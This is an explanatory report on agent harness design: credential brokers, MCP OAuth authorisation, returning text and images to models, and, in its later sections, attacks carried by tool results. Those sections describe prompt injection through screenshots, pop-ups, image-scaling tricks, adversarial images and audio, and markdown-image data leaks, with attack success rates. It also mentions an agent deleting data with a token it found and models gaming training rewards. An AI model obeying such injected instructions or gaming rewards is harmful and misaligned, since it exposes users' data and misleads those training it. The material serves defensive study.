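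A credential broker holds the key outside the sandbox and adds it to approved requests. Suppose the revenue figures are in several currencies and `chart.py` needs exchange rates from a paid service. With Vercel's firewall as the broker, the script sends its request without a key. The firewall decrypts the request, checks that it is going to the right service, adds the key, then re-encrypts the request and forwards it. The script receives only the exchange rates. The operator can also limit the key to particular paths and types of request, so that the script can fetch rates but can't change the account's billing details.

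The broker has no information about a request's purpose, so harmful code can still make any request that the rules permit. The credential itself should therefore have few rights. At PocketOS, a broker would have kept the token out of the file where the agent found it, and a token limited to managing domain names would not have let the agent delete data.

A flaw in a broker can expose the real keys it handles. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* describes a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that let a malicious add-on, once the user had approved it, send the user's real Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub key to an attacker. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0.

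Cowork was designed from the start to keep the user's credentials out of its sandbox. In the desktop version, they stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords. The virtual machine gets a token with reduced rights that lasts for one session, and Anthropic can revoke it without logging the user out. In the cloud version, the sandbox's tokens expire within hours. The sandbox also can't contact the internal addresses where cloud machines can often request their own credentials.

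Connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as a mail account, need credentials that last longer. Anthropic keeps these credentials out of the cloud sandbox. When Claude requests a connector call, Anthropic's servers make the call with the stored token, so code in the sandbox can't steal it. A manipulated agent can still use the connector to send a harmful message.

Short token lifetimes help most when a thief finds a token long after it was issued, for example in an old log. They help much less against an automated attack that uses the token within seconds.

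### Delegating authority to an agent

A user who connects a mail account to an agent is delegating some of their own authority. Giving the agent the account's password would delegate all of it. OAuth, a standard that many websites use for this purpose, lets the user grant a token with limited rights instead. The Model Context Protocol builds its authorisation rules for remote servers on OAuth 2.1. In the version of 28 July 2026, connecting the harness to a remote mail server for the first time would work roughly like this:

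1. The MCP client sends a request without a token. The mail server refuses it and indicates which scopes the client needs. A scope is a named permission, such as sending mail.
2. The client finds out which authorisation server issues tokens for this mail server. The two may belong to different companies.
3. The client opens the authorisation server's page in the user's browser. Its request names the mail server and the scopes it wants, and the user signs in and approves.
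4. The authorisation server returns a temporary code through the browser. If the reply identifies its sender, the client checks that it came from the expected server.
5. The client exchanges the code for an access token. It must also supply a secret that it created before the sign-in, so a thief who intercepts only the code can't use it.
6. The client attaches the token to every request, and the mail server confirms that the token is valid and was issued for this server.

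The user's password goes only to the authorisation server, and neither the model nor the mail server needs it. The client handles the token, so the token does not need to enter the model's context.

The check in the last step keeps a token for one service from working at another. Otherwise, a malicious server that received a user's token could use it elsewhere to act as that user. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a server from passing the client's token to another service. If the mail server needs access to a separate address book, for example, it must get a new token for that service. The rules recommend short-lived access tokens but don't set a maximum lifetime.

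Tabata (2026) argues in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that the July version of MCP introduced no fundamentally new ideas and mainly clarified how established OAuth practice applies to agents. One example is the check on who sent the authorisation reply, which matters more for an agent connected to many servers. An attacker who runs one of the authorisation servers may try to trick the client into sending them a code that an honest server issued. However, authorisation is optional in MCP, and the rules protect only those who follow them.

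The rules also make it easier to add permissions than to remove them. If the agent later tries something its token doesn't cover, the server refuses and lists the scopes required. The client should then request a new token with those scopes and all the ones it requested before. Tabata presents this as useful for long tasks, because the agent doesn't lose permissions it still needs. But a permission the agent needed once stays in every later token. Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO addresses this problem by withdrawing permissions when their purpose ends.

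Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* describes an enterprise option that lets an administrator authorise a connector once, instead of each employee approving it. Employees then get access according to their groups in the company's login system. This avoids hundreds of separate approvals, some of them careless, but a mistake by the administrator affects everyone in the group.

OAuth leaves open whether an agent should act as the user or have its own identity. If it acts as the user, it inherits all the user's permissions, and the mail server's records may not show which messages the user wrote. If it has its own identity, an administrator can give it fewer rights and disable it separately, but someone has to decide each agent's rights. Anthropic considers the question open and expects the answer to combine the two approaches. Cowork's session token is already something of a compromise,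 because it derives from the user's access but has narrower rights and can be revoked separately.

Agents may also delegate to other agents. DeepSeek's platform lets an agent create a sub-project, give it part of the agent's computing quota and grant others permission to manage it. Huang and colleagues explain that no person or agent can grant a permission they don't hold, and that a sub-project can't exceed its parent's limits. These rules apply to managing sandboxes, but the limit on permissions would also help in the invoice example. If the finance agent could use only the rights it received with the request, and not a credential of its own, the stranger's payment would fail.

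### The emailed chart

For the sales chart, these controls could be set up as follows.

| What the job needs | Setting |
|---|---|
| `sales.xlsx` | A read-only mount of a folder that contains nothing else |
| `chart.py` and `chart.png` | A separate writable folder |
| The plotting library | Access to the package index during set-up, and no network after that |
| The mail account | A token on the application's server that permits sending but not reading |
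| The recipient | A permission rule that accepts only Sam's address |

The mail rule has to be separate because a scope for sending mail usually covers any recipient. The harness should also accept attachments only from the writable folder, so that the agent can't attach the workbook itself.

Even with these settings, malicious text in a cell could still cause the agent to write a script that copies the hidden sheet of salaries into the chart as small print. The script would need no network connection, and the email would go to the right person with a permitted attachment. The user might notice the small print by checking the chart before it is sent, but giving the agent a copy of the workbook that contains only the month and revenue columns is more dependable.

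## Returning text, images and other results to the model

A model can use only the part of a tool's output that the harness puts into its context. If `chart.py` draws a chart with overlapping month labels and the harness returns only `exit code 0`, the model can't notice the problem. If the harness returns everything, the model may have to find the one useful line among thousands of others.

### Text from a command

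A command-line program normally writes its results to standard output and its warnings and error messages to standard error. It also returns a numeric exit code, where 0 means success. The harness usually has to combine all three into one block of text.

The sample code in Anthropic's *Bash tool* interleaves standard output and standard error, so an error message appears where the error occurred. An open-source harness library, docs.rs' *claude-agent 0.2.25*, puts all of standard error after standard output, below a divider. With that layout, if a ten-step script prints one warning, the model may be unable to tell which step caused it.

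Harnesses also treat exit codes differently. When a command fails, the docs.rs library writes the exit code at the top of the text but still labels the result a success. *Bash tool runtime*, the documentation of another open-source harness, describes turning every nonzero exit code into a tool error. That can mislead the model too. For example, the search program `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, which may be the desired result.

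Anthropic's shell session keeps its state between calls, so an agent that changes folder in one call is still in that folder in the next. If a command hangs, the harness has to kill the shell and everything it started, then open a new session. The new session won't keep the old working folder or variables, so the harness should report the restart in the tool result.

### Long output and streaming

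Suppose `chart.py` prints 3 MB of text, a 60-byte line for each of 50,000 sales records, and then crashes. The docs.rs library keeps the first 30,000 bytes, or 500 lines, and adds a note that it cut the rest. Since it puts standard error last, the model gets the exit code and 500 sales records but not the error message.

Keeping the end of the output would preserve the message. The OpenAI design that Xu and colleagues describe keeps both the beginning and the end, which seems the safer default because the first lines often contain column names or settings. A harness can also save the full output to a file in the sandbox and return the shortened text with the file's path. The model can then find any omitted text by searching the file, though this takes another call.

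Streaming, or sending output while a command is still running, mainly helps the user. The harness in *Bash tool runtime* sends snapshots of the latest output, so a user can watch a slow job and stop it. In an ordinary agent loop, the model runs again only after the call returns, so it can't react to a warning while the command is still running.

MCP servers can send progress notices on the same connection that will deliver the result. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client can no longer resume this connection if it breaks. The client loses the request and has to send it again with a new ID. Reading a file twice does no harm, but if the mail server had already sent the chart when the connection broke, Sam could receive it twice. A developer could prevent this by giving `send_email` an argument that identifies the message, so the server can detect a repeat. For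 long jobs, an optional extension lets the server immediately return a task handle that the client uses to request the result later.

### What an MCP result can contain

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the 28 July 2026 specification, defines five content types. One result can contain several items of different types.

| Content type | What the server sends | Example |
|---|---|---|
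| Text | The text itself | The column names of `sales.xlsx` |
| Image | The image data and its format | `chart.png` |
| Audio | The audio data and its format | A voicemail about the sales figures |
| Resource link | An address and a name, without the contents | A link to the full sales table |
| Embedded resource | The contents together with their address | The code of `chart.py` |

Video has no separate type, so a server would have to send it as a resource or a series of images. Any item can also have annotations, including its intended audience. A server could mark a picture as meant for the user, and a harness that follows the annotation could display the picture without using any of the model's tokens.

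A result can also include structured content, which is data in JSON, a text format that programs can read reliably. Monthly revenue might look like this:

```json
[{"month": "2026-01", "revenue": 41200},
 {"month": "2026-02", "revenue": 39850}]
```

Since July 2026, structured content can be any JSON value, including a list. A tool can publish an output schema. The server must return structured content that matches the schema, and the client should check that it does.

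The server should repeat the JSON as text for older clients. In one of the specification's own examples, the structured data lists two users with their ID numbers, names and email addresses, but the text version, contrary to this advice, leaves out the ID numbers. If a harness passed on only the text, the model would lack the IDs it might need for its next call.

The specification divides errors into two kinds. A protocol error is a problem with the request itself, such as naming a tool that doesn't exist. The harness may show the model this error, though the model is less likely to be able to fix it. A tool execution error comes back as an ordinary result with the field `isError` set to true, and the harness should pass it on to the model. In the example from Model Context Protocol, the message includes the current date and the rule that a departure date must be in the future. The model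 can use this information to correct its call, which "invalid date" alone would not provide.

### Sending the data or a reference to it

JSON can't hold raw image data, so programs usually convert it to base64, which represents every three bytes as four ordinary characters and therefore adds a third to the size. The result is self-contained, but a harness that resends the whole conversation at each turn also resends every image in it.

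Anthropic's *Vision* describes two alternatives, a web address and the ID of a file the developer has already uploaded. OpenAI also accepts both. A file ID avoids repeated uploads but doesn't reduce the number of tokens, because the model still has to process the whole image.

Returning a path such as `/work/chart.png` also saves tokens, since the model receives only a few characters of text. The model receives the image only when it calls a tool such as `view_image`. This would suit an agent that makes forty charts and needs to inspect only three.

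A reference can also fail if someone changes or deletes the file before the harness opens it, or if the provider's servers can't reach a web address. A link can lead to an unexpectedly large file. The previous version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), gave resource links an optional size field, which a harness could check before fetching anything.

Tools that keep something open between calls, such as a browser page, depend on a similar reference. The July version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) removed sessions, so the server returns a handle, an ordinary string that the model must repeat in later calls. If the harness shortens an old result and cuts out the handle, the agent loses access to the page. MCP recommends that servers return a clear error for an expired or unknown handle, so that the model can respond by opening a new page.

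### From plotting code to image tokens

Suppose `chart.py` ends with these lines:

```python
fig.set_size_inches(10, 7.5)
fig.savefig("chart.png", dpi=200)
```

The chart then reaches the model as follows:

1. The plotting library draws 10 by 7.5 inches at 200 dots per inch, which gives 2000×1500 pixels. At three bytes per pixel, one each for red, green and blue, that is 9 MB.
2. The library saves the picture as a PNG, a format that compresses without losing detail. Most of a chart is blank background, so the file might be only 150 KB.
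3. The harness reads the file and converts it to base64, which brings it to 200 KB.
4. The provider decodes the image and shrinks it if it exceeds the model's limits.
5. The provider divides the image into square patches and turns them into tokens. For recent Claude models, a patch is 28×28 pixels and counts as one token. The chart needs 72 columns and 54 rows of patches, which makes 3,888 tokens.

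Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, so sending it the chart once costs about 1.6 cents.

OpenAI uses larger patches and multiplies their number by 1.2 for GPT-6 Astra. Google's *Media resolution* instead sets an approximate token count for each image based on the level of detail the developer chooses.

| Model | Rule | 2000×1500 chart | 1920×1080 screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
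| Claude 4.7 and later | One token per 28×28 patch, up to 4,784 | 3,888 | 2,691 |
| Earlier Claude models | One token per 28×28 patch, up to 1,568 | 1,564 | 1,560 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default detail | 1.2 tokens per 32×32 patch | 3,554 | 2,448 |
| Gemini 3 and 4 | An amount set by the level of detail | 1,120 (default) | 2,240 (level recommended for computer use) |

These counts don't show which provider is cheapest, because the companies charge different prices per token.

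Compressing an image file more heavily makes the upload faster but doesn't save tokens, because the token count depends on the image's width and height. Anthropic warns that heavy JPEG compression can make text difficult to read.

Earlier Claude models receive the chart at 1269×952 pixels, so a label 20 pixels high shrinks to about 13. Drawing the chart at 100 dots per inch would save tokens, using only 972, but the labels would then be 10 pixels high.

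Some charts are hard for a model to read at any size. OpenAI warns that its models may struggle with graphs whose lines differ in colour or style, such as solid and dashed lines, so it's better for the agent to check the revenue figures as text and use the picture to check the layout.

### From a mouse click to the next screenshot

A computer-use agent works a graphical desktop or browser through screenshots, mouse actions and keystrokes. The desktop usually runs on a virtual display, which draws the screen in memory without a monitor. Suppose the agent has to save the sales chart from the menus of a spreadsheet program. With the tools described in Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, one step might go like this:

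1. The model returns two tool calls, a left click at the coordinates (512, 742) and a screenshot.
2. The harness delivers the click to the virtual display.
3. The spreadsheet program receives the click and redraws its window with a menu open.
4. The harness captures the screen, saves it as a PNG and converts it to base64.
5. The harness returns the text "OK" for the click and the image for the screenshot, each with the ID of its call.
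6. The model processes the image and chooses its next action, such as clicking "Save As".

An uncompressed 1920×1080 colour screenshot takes up 1920 × 1080 × 3 = 6,220,800 bytes, or about 6.2 MB. Base64 encoding increases that to about 8.3 MB, so compression matters much more when the agent takes a screenshot at every step than when it returns a single chart.

If the harness shrinks a screenshot before sending it to the model, it must convert the model's click coordinates back to the screen's scale. A 4K screen has 3840×2160 pixels, but the largest image of that shape that recent Claude models accept is 2576×1449. According to Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, the API rejects a larger screenshot from the computer-use tools instead of shrinking it, so the harness has to do so. If the model then clicks 2,000 pixels from the left edge of the smaller image, the harness must multiply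 by 3840/2576 and click 2,981 pixels from the left edge of the screen. Without this conversion, the click would land nearly 1,000 pixels too far left. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* calls shrinking screenshots in advance the most effective improvement a developer can make.

*CUA-SPEEDRUN* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard systems take roughly 2–3 seconds from issuing an action to receiving the new screenshot. Over 50 steps, this adds 100–150 seconds, not counting the time the model takes to generate responses.

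The model usually takes up more of the task time than waiting for the desktop does. In one configuration that Aggarwal and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview averaged 56 steps and 492 seconds per task. At 2–3 seconds a step, waiting for the desktop would take 112–168 of those seconds, or roughly a quarter to a third. When they raised the model's reasoning effort, it generated more text but needed only 32.5 steps and 268 seconds per task.

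Aggarwal and colleagues also built a faster system that returns a screenshot within 2–28 milliseconds, so fifty steps would involve at most 1.4 seconds of waiting. But a program may need longer than 28 milliseconds to redraw its window. In one run, the agent opened a "Save As" dialog and received a screenshot without it. The dialog appeared in the next screenshot, 5.8 seconds later, although the agent had done nothing in between. Such delays can make a task take longer overall, because the agent spends time on extra waits and actions. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that models have not learned to work with desktops that respond at different speeds. A harness could wait until the screen stops changing before returning a screenshot, though a playing video or a blinking cursor would complicate this.

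Claude can also save time by sending several actions in one response, such as clicking on a field, typing a filename and taking a screenshot. Anthropic tells developers to run these actions in order and stop at the first failure, since typing after a missed click could put the text in the wrong place. The harness must still return a result for every action, marking those after the failure as not executed. If a person has to approve important actions, the harness should ask before each one, because a single response could both fill in a form and submit it.

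Screenshots also build up in the context. On a recent Claude model, 50 screenshots at 1920×1080 take up about 135,000 tokens. If the harness resends every earlier screenshot at each step, the model receives 1 + 2 + … + 50 = 1,275 images in total, or about 3.4 million tokens. Providers charge less for repeated input they have cached. A harness can also drop old screenshots, but the agent may then lose information that appeared only in them.

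### Cropping, enlarging and drawing with code

A model can inspect part of an image more closely by writing code to crop the image. This helps most when the provider has shrunk the original. For example, a 7680×4320-pixel image would reach a recent Claude model at 2576×1449, with about one-ninth of its pixels. If the original file is still in the sandbox, the model can crop out a 2560×1440 region and receive it at full resolution.

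*S1-VL* (2026), by the research group ScienceOne AI, describes a model trained to work this way on scientific images. Its harness gives it each image along with the file's path, width and height. The model might inspect a corner of the sales chart with code like this:

```python
from PIL import Image
img = Image.open("/mnt/data/images/chart.png")
crop = img.crop((1400, 300, 2000, 700))
crop = crop.resize((1800, 1200))
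crop.save("/mnt/data/images/temp/corner.png")
print("/mnt/data/images/temp/corner.png")
```

The harness returns the enlarged corner as a new image, and the model continues from there. The model can also draw lines or boxes, for example to compare the heights of two bars.

The code needs the path because Python cannot open the image directly from the model's context. The dimensions let the model work out where to cut. The sandbox must also keep its files and variables between calls, so a second edit can start from `corner.png` or from `img`. *S1-VL* uses one Python session for each task and destroys it afterwards. Each piece of code has 60 seconds to run, and the model gets at most eight turns with images.

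On HRBench-8K, a test of fine detail in very large images, S1-VL scored 93.5, compared with 77.0 for the model it started from. On V*, which involves finding small objects, the score rose from 86.9 to 92.7. These gains reflect both image editing and extensive extra training. ScienceOne AI removed parts of the training to measure their effects. Without the final stage, which trained the model to use image tools through trial and error, the score on a similar test with 4K images fell from 91.4 to 86.4. But none of these comparisons included the finished model with the tool switched off, so they don't show how much the editing itself contributes.

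Too much image editing can also lower a model's accuracy. ScienceOne AI normally removed image operations that contributed nothing to the answer from its training examples. When it left them in, the model called the tool unnecessarily, and its score on a medical test fell from 58.4 to 51.4.

In *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller model to combine code with web search. The sandbox can return edited images, measurements, plots and logs. On RealX-Bench, their own test of perception, search and reasoning, the trained model scored 28.3, the model it started from scored 22.3 with the same search tools, and people scored 70.0. The improvement was 10.0 points on questions that depended on search but only 2.4 on those that depended on perception, so the result is weak evidence that editing images helps.

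Both projects had trouble getting their models to use tools sensibly. An early version of S1-VL's training rewarded the model for making few tool calls, and the model stopped making any. Hong and colleagues tried rewarding their model for writing code, and it learned to produce a single block of meaningless comments for each question. They solved this by first training it on worked examples of tool use.

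### Audio, video and documents

An MCP server can return audio that the model cannot process. The harness then has to convert the audio into something the model accepts, usually a transcript, or leave it out.

Gemini accepts audio and video directly. Google counts 25 tokens for each second of audio and 70 for each frame of video, or 280 per frame at the resolution meant for reading small text. At one frame per second, a ten-minute screen recording with sound would take 42,000 tokens for the frames and 15,000 for the sound. At the higher resolution, the frames would take 168,000. Google also has an agentic mode that loads only selected parts of a video, and developers can combine it with a low resolution to save more tokens.

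Gemini uses 560 tokens for a PDF by default, presumably for each page. Google says that more detail rarely helps the model read standard documents. Anthropic also turns PDF pages into images on its servers, at a size the developer can't control. If the small print in a table matters, the agent may do better to convert that page to an image itself and enlarge the table.

### What conversion loses

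Converting a result to text or still images makes it usable by more models but always discards something.

| Original | Common conversion | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Printed rows | Formulas, cell colours, other sheets |
| PDF | Extracted text | Figures, column layout, reading order |
| Picture | Written description | Exact positions, and details the description leaves out |
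| Speech | Transcript | Tone, pauses, who is speaking |
| Video | Selected frames | Sound, and anything that happens between frames |

A common Python function for reading spreadsheets loads only the first sheet unless the script specifies otherwise. An agent that used it to print the first five rows of `sales.xlsx` would not learn that the workbook also had a hidden sheet of salaries, and might then attach the whole workbook to an email.

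Converting text to an image also has drawbacks. A screenshot of a terminal takes 2,691 tokens on a recent Claude model no matter how few words it shows, and the model may misread a digit that it would have received exactly as text. Anthropic also says Claude receives no metadata from image files, so an agent asked when a photograph was taken would have to read the date from the file with code.

A written description is especially risky because whoever produces it has to guess what will matter later. "A bar chart of monthly revenue" is accurate, but it doesn't help an agent check for overlapping labels. If the harness keeps the original file and includes its path with the description, the agent can open the original later.

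## Attacks and errors carried by tool results

A sandbox limits what a script such as `chart.py` can do, but the script's output has to leave the sandbox to be useful. The harness passes that output to a model that may also have an email tool outside the sandbox. If the output contains an instruction to send an email and the model follows it, the sandbox does not block the email.

Using only trusted tools doesn't prevent attacks carried by tool results. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks and then loads a README file with malicious instructions into the model's context. An audit of the connector's code doesn't cover the README, which a stranger can write.

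Results can do harm in three places, each of which needs a different defence.

| Where the harm occurs | How it happens | In the spreadsheet job |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Content steers its next action | A picture in the workbook tells it to email every customer |
| The program that decodes or displays a result | Malformed data exploits a bug | A corrupt `chart.png` runs code in the harness |
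| The user's screen | Displaying an answer sends data out | The answer includes a remote image whose address contains the revenue figures |

### Words in a screenshot

Prompt injection works through images because models can read the text in them. Computer-use agents are especially exposed because their screenshots include advertisements, pop-ups and other people's messages.

When an instruction in text conflicts with one in an image, models tend to follow the text. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six models such pairs of instructions. All six favoured the text, by a factor of about 2 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 300 for Kimi-K2.6. But when the image held the only instruction, they followed it almost every time. The researchers attribute the preference to training, which teaches models to follow instructions mostly through text. Further training on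 harmless instructions in images weakened the preference, so it may fade as companies train models to work from screenshots.

An attack can also look like ordinary web content. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 web pages with ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a notice that the user's session had expired and a "Sign in" button. The button led to a fake login page, a fake permission page or a file download. Its destination was in the page's HTML code but did not appear in the screenshot.

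One study tested a pop-up attack on two agents based on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model. One agent worked from screenshots alone, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons and links. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 92.0% and 89.3% of runs. An attacker who knew how each defence worked then revised the pop-up over up to ten rounds. Across 10 or 11 defences, the revised attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average.

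These rates may not apply to the strongest commercial models. An attack on the login pages also counted as successful if the agent typed anything into the form, even if it wasn't a real password. But the result shows why a detector given only the screenshot can fail, because the harmful part of these attacks was outside the screenshot. Several of the same defences had cut attack success to nearly zero on older test pages whose pop-ups openly stated the malicious task.

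A network allowlist could block an unfamiliar destination even if the pop-up looked innocent. An allowlist is practical for an agent that uses three company websites, but much less so for one that has to search the open web.

### Images that change when they shrink

When a provider or harness shrinks an image to a quarter of its width and height, the simplest method keeps only one pixel in sixteen. These pixels are scattered thinly across the original, so a person may not notice a pattern in them, but they make up the entire smaller image. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels but give some more weight than others, which creates a similar vulnerability.

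Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) demonstrated the attack on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. A user uploaded an image that looked harmless, but the shrunken version contained instructions. The agent followed them and sent data from the user's Google Calendar to an attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The user saw no preview of the smaller image. The configuration approved every call to Zapier automatically, so the user got no permission prompt that would have given them a chance to stop the theft.

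The security company also made the attack work on Google Assistant, Gemini's web interface and Vertex AI Studio, among others. Vertex AI Studio showed the user only the full-size original image. The attacker has to work out which shrinking method a system uses, because an image made for one method may not work with another.

*SnapGuard* (2026) proposes a detector for attacks in screenshots and distinguishes attacks that alter pixels from attacks that write instructions on the page. Resizing attacks combine the two by altering pixels so that writing appears when the image is shrunk. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) measured how much shrinking this takes. They generated 300 images, each 512×512 pixels, with a phrase hidden in a textured scene. They counted an attack as a success if a model reported the phrase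 after shrinking but not at full size.

| Size after shrinking | Average success on four commercial models |
|---|---|
| 64×64 | 58.75% |
| 128×128 | 17.68% |
| 224×224 | 6.85% |
| 336×336 | 5.60% |

The four models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini 3 Flash. Shrinking a 4K screenshot for a recent Claude model reduces its width by a factor of about 1.5, which is close to the mildest setting in the table. That is reassuring about this particular attack, but its images were designed for the harshest setting, and an attacker who knew the actual reduction could design images for that.

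A model can also read a hidden phrase without obeying it. When Zhao and colleagues put the images on web pages, the share of runs in which Gemini 3 Flash reported a hidden instruction rose from 37.33% to 67.67%, but the share with a relevant harmful action rose only from 2.33% to 4.00%. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern.

### Images and sounds with no readable message

Some altered images steer a model without containing words at any size. An attacker with a copy of the model can repeatedly adjust an image's pixels until the model responds with the output the attacker wants. The result may look to a person like an ordinary illustration with some noise.

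In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) placed such images on technical web pages and gave five open computer-use agents harmless tasks that led them to those pages. The images were meant to make the agent open a terminal and run a damaging command, such as one that copies a private key or stops a service. Across 600 cases, the model produced the attacker's command in 84.5%, the harness accepted it as an action in 47.0%, and the command had its intended effect in 20.3%. In one successful case, the agent ran the command and then went back to installing the program the user had asked for.

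The final rate ranged from 55.8% for an agent based on Qwen3.5-4B to zero for one based on UI-TARS-1.5-7B, although the UI-TARS model produced the attacker's command every time. The zero rate was partly due to the UI-TARS agent's tendency to click in the wrong place or repeat itself.

The attack has two large practical limits. Each image was built for the same model it attacked, so the results are weak evidence about closed models. Position also mattered. In a separate check, an image worked in 11 of 12 attempts at its intended position and in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions. A different window size might therefore defeat the attack, but it would not be a reliable defence.

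Sound can carry the same kind of attack. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, altered recordings in ways that resembled natural echo. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across 13 audio models and six kinds of misbehaviour, even though the attacker did not know what the user would ask. The attack caused voice agents from Mistral AI and Microsoft Azure to make unauthorised tool calls, including emailing out a user's information. The attacker needs the model's parameters, but for a commercial model, those of a related published model can be enough.

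If an agent needs only the words of a voicemail, a separate transcription program would probably remove most of this risk, because the main model would never receive the altered audio. The transcript could still contain a spoken instruction, which the harness should treat like any other untrusted text.

Live microphones are also a risk because anyone nearby can supply the sound. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) overlaid disguised commands on a user's speech. The attacks succeeded 69.10% of the time on average against Gemini 3 Pro with simulated tools. Their defence separates the voices and checks whether they belong to the same speaker. It detected attacks with up to 96% accuracy, but false alarms rose when several people were talking.

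### Files that attack the decoder

Before a harness can shrink `chart.png`, a program has to decode it, often outside the sandbox. Decoders are complicated, and many are written in languages that don't prevent memory errors. A malformed file might state one size and contain data for another, causing a faulty decoder to write past the end of the memory reserved for the image. In the worst case, the attacker can then run code in the harness, where the credentials are. Attackers were already exploiting a flaw of this sort in Google's widely used WebP image library when Google fixed it in 2023.

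A file can also use too much memory without exploiting a bug. A blank PNG of 50,000×50,000 pixels compresses to a small file but expands to 7.5 GB when decoded. The harness should read the stated dimensions and refuse an oversized image before decoding it.

To guard against decoder bugs, the harness should have images decoded in a second sandbox with no network, no credentials and a memory limit. This sandbox should be separate from the one that ran `chart.py`, since code there could interfere with the decoder. It should return plain pixels of a known size, which the harness can handle with very simple code. A process sandbox starts quickly enough to add little time to a computer-use step. This protects only the harness, because the model still receives any instruction written in the picture.

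Text can also attack the program that displays it. Terminals treat certain character sequences as commands, for example to move the cursor or erase a line, so a harness should remove these sequences from tool results before printing the results.

Attackers have found flaws in the software around models. The hacking contest Pwn2Own added a category for coding agents in Berlin in 2026. According to Rashidi, an entry had to use something like a web page, a code repository or a media file to exploit the agent's own software during ordinary use, and persuading the model to say something didn't count. One entry earned $40,000 for exploiting a single bug in how Codex neutralised special input, and two entries succeeded against Cursor. Several attempts on Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the companies already knew about. The results don't show how many of these flaws involve images or other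 media.

### Answers that leak data when displayed

Many chat interfaces display formatted text, including images from other websites. A malicious cell in `sales.xlsx` could use this to steal the revenue figures:

1. The model follows the cell's instruction and puts an image in its answer. The image's web address points to the attacker's server and includes the figures.
2. The interface displays the answer, and the user's browser requests the image.
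3. The attacker's server records the requested address, with the figures in it.

The user doesn't have to click on anything. Blocking the sandbox's network connection makes no difference, because the request comes from the user's browser.

The most dependable defence is for the interface to load only images that the harness has already stored, such as `chart.png`, and to show other images as links with their full addresses. The drawback is that answers can't include pictures straight from the web. Fetching the image through the provider's server hides the user's location but still sends out the figures, because they are part of the address.

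An allowlist of image hosts gives less protection than it appears to, for the same reason that the allowlist in Cowork failed. In 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw called EchoLeak in its 365 Copilot assistant. The attack sent a request to an address on a permitted Microsoft domain, which forwarded it to the attacker.

### Checking results before the model receives them

In Claude Code and Cowork, proxies can inspect a tool's results before they enter the model's context. Anthropic says that a small, fast model can inspect them and that results from networked tools need the same scanning as web pages. Anthropic accepts that this scanning adds some delay.

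A text filter cannot read an image. Extracting the words from the image first helps with instructions written openly on a page, but it would miss the subtler attacks. The words in the pop-ups were harmless, the resized images had no readable message at full size, and the images in *AgentHijack* had no message at all. At a minimum, the scanner should receive the image at the same size as the model does.

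Detectors made for images have had mixed results. In the table, "adapted" means that the attacker revised the attack to get past that defence.

| Defence | Test | Attacks that still succeeded | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SnapGuard*, which examines screenshots | Fixed pop-ups, then adapted ones | 16–24%, then 78–81% | No false alarms on 120 runs with clean pages or cookie banners |
| DeAction, which compares each action with the user's task | Adapted pop-ups | 74–88% | False alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs for one agent and 5 of 60 for the other |
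| WARD, retrained on the pop-up attacks | Fixed pop-ups | 0% | False alarms on 39–77% of harmless pop-ups |
| ScaleGuard, which compares an image at several sizes | Resized images | 24%, down from 61% | Ten model views for every image |

The first three rows come from Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, and the last from Zhao and colleagues. *SnapGuard* did well at first partly because many of the test pages happened to be plain, and nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity. Most of the protection disappeared once the attacker changed the background. The retrained version of WARD apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general, which would make it hard to use on the web, where pop-ups are common.

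ScaleGuard rejects an image if text appears consistently in shrunken versions of it but not at full size. Ordinary clean-up, such as blurring or recompressing the image, had almost no effect on the same attack. ScaleGuard rejected none of 70 harmless images, but with so few, the true false-alarm rate could be about 4%. When the attacker adapted to ScaleGuard once, the attack succeeded 15.0% of the time with the detector, compared with 42.5% without it.

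A simpler check is to show the user the exact image the model will receive, which Trail of Bits recommends wherever a system shrinks images. The preview is accurate only if the harness shrinks the image itself and the provider doesn't shrink it again. Previews suit a person who uploads one picture, but users are unlikely to inspect fifty screenshots in a row. Trail of Bits' first choice is to limit the size of uploads and not shrink images at all. It considers the strongest defence to be a design that prevents text in an image from triggering a sensitive tool call without the user's confirmation.

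The models' preference for text suggests another defence, which Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested. They turned every text result into an image of that text and left the user's request as text. They then combined the best attacks found by software and by people, who spent 144 hours trying to break the defence. On AgentDojo, the worst-case attack success rate fell from 97.6% to 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 83.3% to 31.0% for GPT-5.4 mini. But both models' completion rates fell by 9 to 10 percentage points on a software-engineering test, where a single misread character can break a program. The method does not protect against attacks that already arrive as images.

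### Pages that change before the click

A screenshot is already out of date when the model begins to reason about it. *Atomicity for Agents* describes an advertisement on the Forbes homepage that loads late and covers part of the page. If an agent chose where to click before the advertisement appeared, it may click the advertisement instead and leave the site. A malicious page can time such a change deliberately.

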